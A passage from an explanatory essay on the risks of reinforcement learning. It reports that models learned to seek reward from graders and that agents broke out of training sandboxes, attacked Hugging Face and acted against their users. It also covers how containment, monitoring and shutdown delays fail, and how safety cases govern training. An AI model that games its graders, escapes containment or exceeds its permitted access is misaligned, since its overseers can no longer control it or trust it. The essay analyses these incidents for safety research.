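With one environment, the shortcut keeps its tenfold lead, but with ten environments the general strategy becomes about 50 times as common as the shortcut. If the general strategy had started ten times rarer, it would finish at about 102, behind the shortcut with two environments but still ahead with ten. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier mathematical model, enough variety can also make reward-seeking dominate even when it is very rare at the start.

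The example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of training, but a real model may never try a very rare strategy. Training in the example also favours any strategy that works on every task, including reading the instructions carefully and checking one's work. Following the grader does better than following the instructions only where the two conflict, as they do in broken tasks. The o3 experiments don't test the prediction, because they followed a single run and did not vary its mix of tasks.

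If the prediction is right, developers face an awkward choice about how much to vary training tasks. Varying them is the usual way to correct a wrong lesson. For example, an agent that has learned to run to the right will learn to look for the coin if the coin appears in different places. Højmark and colleagues point out that variety may not correct reward-seeking, because a model that correctly anticipates each grader scores well however varied the tasks are. Developers also want variety because it improves ability, as Apple's experiments on tool use suggest.

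### Training good conduct

RL can reinforce good conduct by the same mechanism. In 2026, OpenAI trained models with RL on realistic situations in areas such as health, science and education, rewarding traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. It then tested them on more than 50 separate benchmarks of alignment and beneficial behaviour. The models scored better than a baseline that used the same compute on over 80% of these. The gains extended beyond the areas used in training and persisted when testers put the models under pressure to misbehave.

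Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce the main results with open models and their own data. They succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B after 100 training steps, each with 16 attempts at 32 prompts. The trained model did better in areas outside its training and was harder to corrupt with prompts that assigned it a harmful persona. Results on two other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial data was not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

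High scores for good conduct are hard to interpret if the model is also reward-seeking. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise only 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and on that test alone it would have looked fairly trustworthy. Safety training can have the same problem. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an early method for training models not to scheme, where scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. Højmark and colleagues report that this training generalized significantly less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

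Researchers could give copies of a well-behaved model opposite beliefs about its grader to help show whether its good conduct depends on being graded. Samyani and Jozdien have published the code, data and checkpoints for their models, so other researchers could run this test on them.

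## Whether the claim holds in a narrower form

The incidents at Alibaba and OpenAI count against the claim that all of training is harmless. A defender can still make weaker claims, such as that pretraining is harmless, that sandboxes contain what a model does in RL, that RL adds no dangerous abilities, or that the harm so far has been small and developers have caught it.

### Pretraining alone

The claim still holds for pretraining, even for the largest models of 2026, because nothing executes their output during it. But pretraining is now a smaller part of training than it was when Barak put its share at 99.9%.

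The limited claim is useful in practice because it places the change in risk at the first rollout. Before then, the pretrained model has not run any commands, and a developer can secure its weights and decide what to do next. But the developer will also know little about what the model could do as an agent. Finding out requires giving it tools and letting it act, which ends the protection of pretraining.

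*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a LessWrong post from late 2024, argues that developers should go no further than prediction, apart from light RL to make models helpful. The argument depends on what training rewards, not on whether anyone executes the model's output, since the author accepts systems that let such a model use tools. A model that learns to imitate human writing is under little pressure to exceed human ability or plan ahead. RL rewards whatever leads to a correct result, so it encourages planning, and the model's written reasoning may stop reflecting how it reached its answer. The author considers RL on real-world tasks far more dangerous than RL on mathematics, and RL on mathematics more dangerous than prediction.

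One commenter objected that, of two equally capable systems, a weaker predictor that reasons at length in writing is easier to oversee than a stronger one that works out the answer internally. The author replied that ability should not be held fixed, because the first priority is to avoid dangerous levels of ability. OpenAI's experience gives each position some support. Its monitors found much of the misconduct by reading chains of thought, but RL had reinforced some of that misconduct. Another commenter put the chance that humanity would stop at pure language models at about 0%, and developers have since greatly expanded their use of RL.

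### RL in a sealed sandbox

According to the containment version of the claim, a model does act during RL, but its actions can't reach anything of value. If a sandbox has no connection to other machines and the training program deletes it after scoring the work, a command that erases the disk destroys only what would soon have been deleted anyway. Only a score and a record of the rollout leave the sandbox. These change the weights, and staff can read them. Pretraining also changes the weights, and staff may read samples from it too, so RL of this kind would be nearly as inert as pretraining.

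A sandbox's protection weakens as models improve, unlike the protection pretraining offers. A sandbox runs the model's output, so it contains the model only as long as the model can't find a flaw in the surrounding software. A developer therefore has to show again, for each stronger model, that containment works.

The number of rollouts also matters. Suppose a sandbox's inner barrier fails in one rollout out of 10,000, and an outer barrier fails independently at the same rate. Both then fail in one rollout out of 100 million. Amazon created 3.13 million sandboxes in two weeks, and across that many, the chance of even one escape is about 3%. But if the flaw that opens the inner barrier also opens the outer one 1% of the time, one rollout in a million escapes, and the expected number of escapes is about three. The failure rates are invented, but they show how shared weaknesses can make escapes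 much more likely. OpenAI's package server was a shared weakness because many sandboxes depended on it. Escapes can also become more common during training, since RL reinforces an escape that helps earn a reward.

Sealing a sandbox also conflicts with the need for realistic tasks. Customers want agents that install packages, search the web and deal with people. To train these skills offline, a developer has to provide substitutes, such as stored packages, saved web pages and simulated users. If a file is missing, the task may become impossible, and OpenAI's agents began looking for ways out when they were given impossible tasks. A badly prepared sealed environment can therefore encourage the behaviour it is supposed to contain. Cursor's training on real users cannot be sealed, because the rewards come from customers' reactions.

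### OpenAI's changes after the July intrusion

OpenAI's attempt to improve containment after the Hugging Face intrusion is the best test of containment so far. The company stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each job before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in RL on the latest models intended for release. In August, the largest planned RL run was still on hold.

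OpenAI isolated its sandboxes more strictly and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It had previously focused monitoring on the jobs it considered riskiest, but now required it for all RL and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. Generation takes about a quarter of RL's FLOP, so this would raise the total by only about 5%, though chip time would increase by more. The delays to research were probably a greater burden than the extra compute.

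These changes did not prevent another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model found a gap in the network filtering of a restricted training environment. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training again. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades made since the Hugging Face attack were insufficient.

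OpenAI resumed RL on its most advanced models on 1 October, this time with no internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls the new setting an "offline world". OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the barriers, and the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that they had found several more weaknesses.

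It is better for testers to find such flaws than for a model to find them during training, and a thorough search will usually find some. OpenAI's decision to resume offline also suggests that a leading developer can do frontier RL without live internet access, although the training may be less realistic. Containment can therefore make RL much safer, but whether it works depends on the software in use at the time, and at OpenAI it failed in May and again in September.

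Even perfect containment would not change what a model learns from RL, so a model that learns to cheat in a sealed sandbox may still cheat after release. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) made a broader criticism in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. He approved of some of OpenAI's planned repairs but thought the company was wrong to treat the problem as mostly prosaic.

### Karnofsky's objection to counting compute

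In his 2023 exchange with Barak, Karnofsky doubted that the split between pretraining compute and agent compute was very informative. He thought pretraining might teach a model in detail what a person with a goal would do to find security flaws and overcome obstacles. A developer could then add scaffolding, software that directs a model towards a goal, and quickly have a capable agent without much training on agent tasks. His example was Voyager, a program that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft. He thought it seemed fairly competent without extensive training on the game, though he said he did not know the system well.

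Barak accepted this, but answered that the separation between a "brain" without goals and the simple "will" added to it still matters for safety, because most of the training time comes before the will is added. The separation also means that different agents can use the same brain for different purposes. For example, a defender could use the same model as an attacker, whereas a human hacker has to be persuaded to help repair systems.

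Karnofsky replied that getting this help could still be risky if models learned to deceive or manipulate the people who rewarded them. He did not think Barak's points justified confidence that no AI would escape soon. Barak then argued that an escaped AI might have a harder time hiding than an escaped prisoner, because a very large model needs so much computing infrastructure. Karnofsky thought this could make escaped AIs easier to track, but only with a large effort, and he saw no sign of one.

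Karnofsky's argument about compute is stronger than Barak's. Barak shows that most of training is safe, but if a training run is inert for 99 days and agentic on the last, the whole run is still as dangerous as that last day. Later results, such as ROME's use of RL on only about 2,000 tasks, also support Karnofsky's view that a capable agent may need little training in acting.

Barak's point about infrastructure applies to an AI that copies itself elsewhere and has to keep running there. OpenAI's agents didn't need to do this because they attacked Hugging Face over the network while running on OpenAI's own chips. The model's size therefore did not protect anyone.

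If Karnofsky is right, the reply was already weak when RL took up 0.1% of compute. The growth of RL weakens it further mainly because models now take many more actions during training.

### Whether RL teaches dangerous abilities or brings them out

Another defence is that RL only brings out abilities a model already has. If so, RL doesn't make a model fundamentally more dangerous, and nearly everything the model can do still comes from the inert stage. Experiments on this have had mixed results, but the defence fails for the training period either way.

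Suppose first that RL teaches a dangerous ability, such as breaking out of a certain kind of sandbox. Methods like GRPO can reinforce only what the model has done in a rollout. The ability must therefore appear at least once as a lucky success before training can make it common, and the model acquires it by using it. A test before RL would find little or nothing. (A teacher model can also pass on an ability through imitation, but then the student has it at its next rollout.)

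Now suppose that the model already has the ability and RL only brings it out. The model could then use it from the first rollout, although it may rarely do so. If it breaks out in one attempt out of 10,000, a tester who gives it 100 attempts has only about a 1% chance of seeing a breakout. An RL stage of five million rollouts would include about 500 breakouts, even if training never made them more likely. Elicitation therefore doesn't make RL safe, and it means that the model could do harm earlier in RL.

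Many real cases probably fall between the two, with RL making a model reliable enough to combine steps it could already do. In these cases, the model practises the steps from the start and becomes able to complete a whole intrusion while acting.

This dilemma shows that if a finished model has a dangerous ability that requires taking actions, there was probably a period in agentic RL when it had that ability and could act. It doesn't show that the model did any harm, because that would also require an inclination to use the ability harmfully and enough reach to affect something that matters. For example, a model that practises only mathematics may know a great deal about breaking into computers, but it has no tools to do it with.

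A model's inclination to attack can vary widely even when its ability stays the same. After the July intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the computers around it during ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model). This is good evidence that a capable model will not inevitably attack whatever it can reach.

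But conditions may be less favourable in training than in a finished product because, as OpenAI notes, models in development may not have completed their safety training. A developer that cannot yet rely on a model to behave safely has to limit what the model can reach, so safety again depends on containment.

### Whether limited harm and detection are reassuring

The known incidents did far less damage than people worried about AI escaping tend to fear, and nobody has reported injuries or lasting disruption. OpenAI also says the monitoring it had in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

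This record is less reassuring than it seems because it includes only the incidents that somebody detected. The number of known incidents has also grown as investigators looked harder. KSL reports that by October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. METR documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those agents were in internal use, so the figure is not a count of incidents during training.

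Detection also has to come early enough to matter. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour in July before OpenAI realized its own models were responsible. In September, monitoring took only 15 minutes, but a typical agent in one of DeepSeek's container sandboxes could almost finish its task in that time.

An alert also prevents harm only if a person or program responds by stopping the model. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the job unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Even within these limits, an agent could keep acting for up to an hour after the problem was detected, which is enough time to do a lot.

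OpenAI has since shortened this process. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes an automatic stop when monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Research jobs must also stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures would address the September failure if they work, but the 35-second limit doesn't cover the time between the model's first unauthorized action and the order.

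The small amount of harm so far is therefore evidence about the models and systems of 2025 and 2026. It doesn't limit what a more capable model could do between an escape and a shutdown.

### Safety checks during training

Developers tested models during training long before these incidents. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies' policies typically called for evaluations during training as well as before and after release. OpenAI gave outside testers copies of GPT-4o from different stages of training, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. But such tests mostly help a developer decide what a model needs before release, and they don't necessarily establish whether the next week of training is safe.

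OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, required safeguards before release for a model that reached the "High" level of a dangerous ability. A model that reached the more serious "Critical" level also needed them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. But OpenAI's agents had started their message board in May, during training runs for other models. A rule based on ability can therefore take effect too late if less capable models already behave badly in weak sandboxes.

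OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal requirements such as the EU's AI Act, covers models used outside the company and only some internal ones. It also depends on legal compute thresholds. A threshold for total compute counts a FLOP of prediction the same as a FLOP of agentic RL, so it can identify a large model but not when in training the model starts to act.

In August, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour "throughout all of training". Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Safety cases usually concern deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), for example, defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably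 safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal applies the idea to training, although the company says it is working towards full safety cases.

OpenAI's proposed process is fairly demanding. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that a colleague must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders in research and safety then review the case, and each can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff leave a high-priority alert unanswered for too long. If someone discovers a flaw that undermines the safety case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run. The company was still putting these guidelines into practice in late September.

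The word "continuing" in OpenAI's proposal is important because, if RL can teach new abilities, a safety case written before the first rollout may be out of date a month later. A developer therefore has to repeat its tests on new checkpoints and keep checking whether the sandbox can still contain the model.

Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which loses time and money when a run stops. METR has called for independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants these researchers to establish whether particular RL runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and to have access to the models, full transcripts and training data. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside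 the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, but it is a pilot that OpenAI set up voluntarily.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's life. It emphasizes sandboxes during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring when staff begin to use the model. An earlier case shows why testing before internal use is not enough on its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole runs before letting some staff use the model again.
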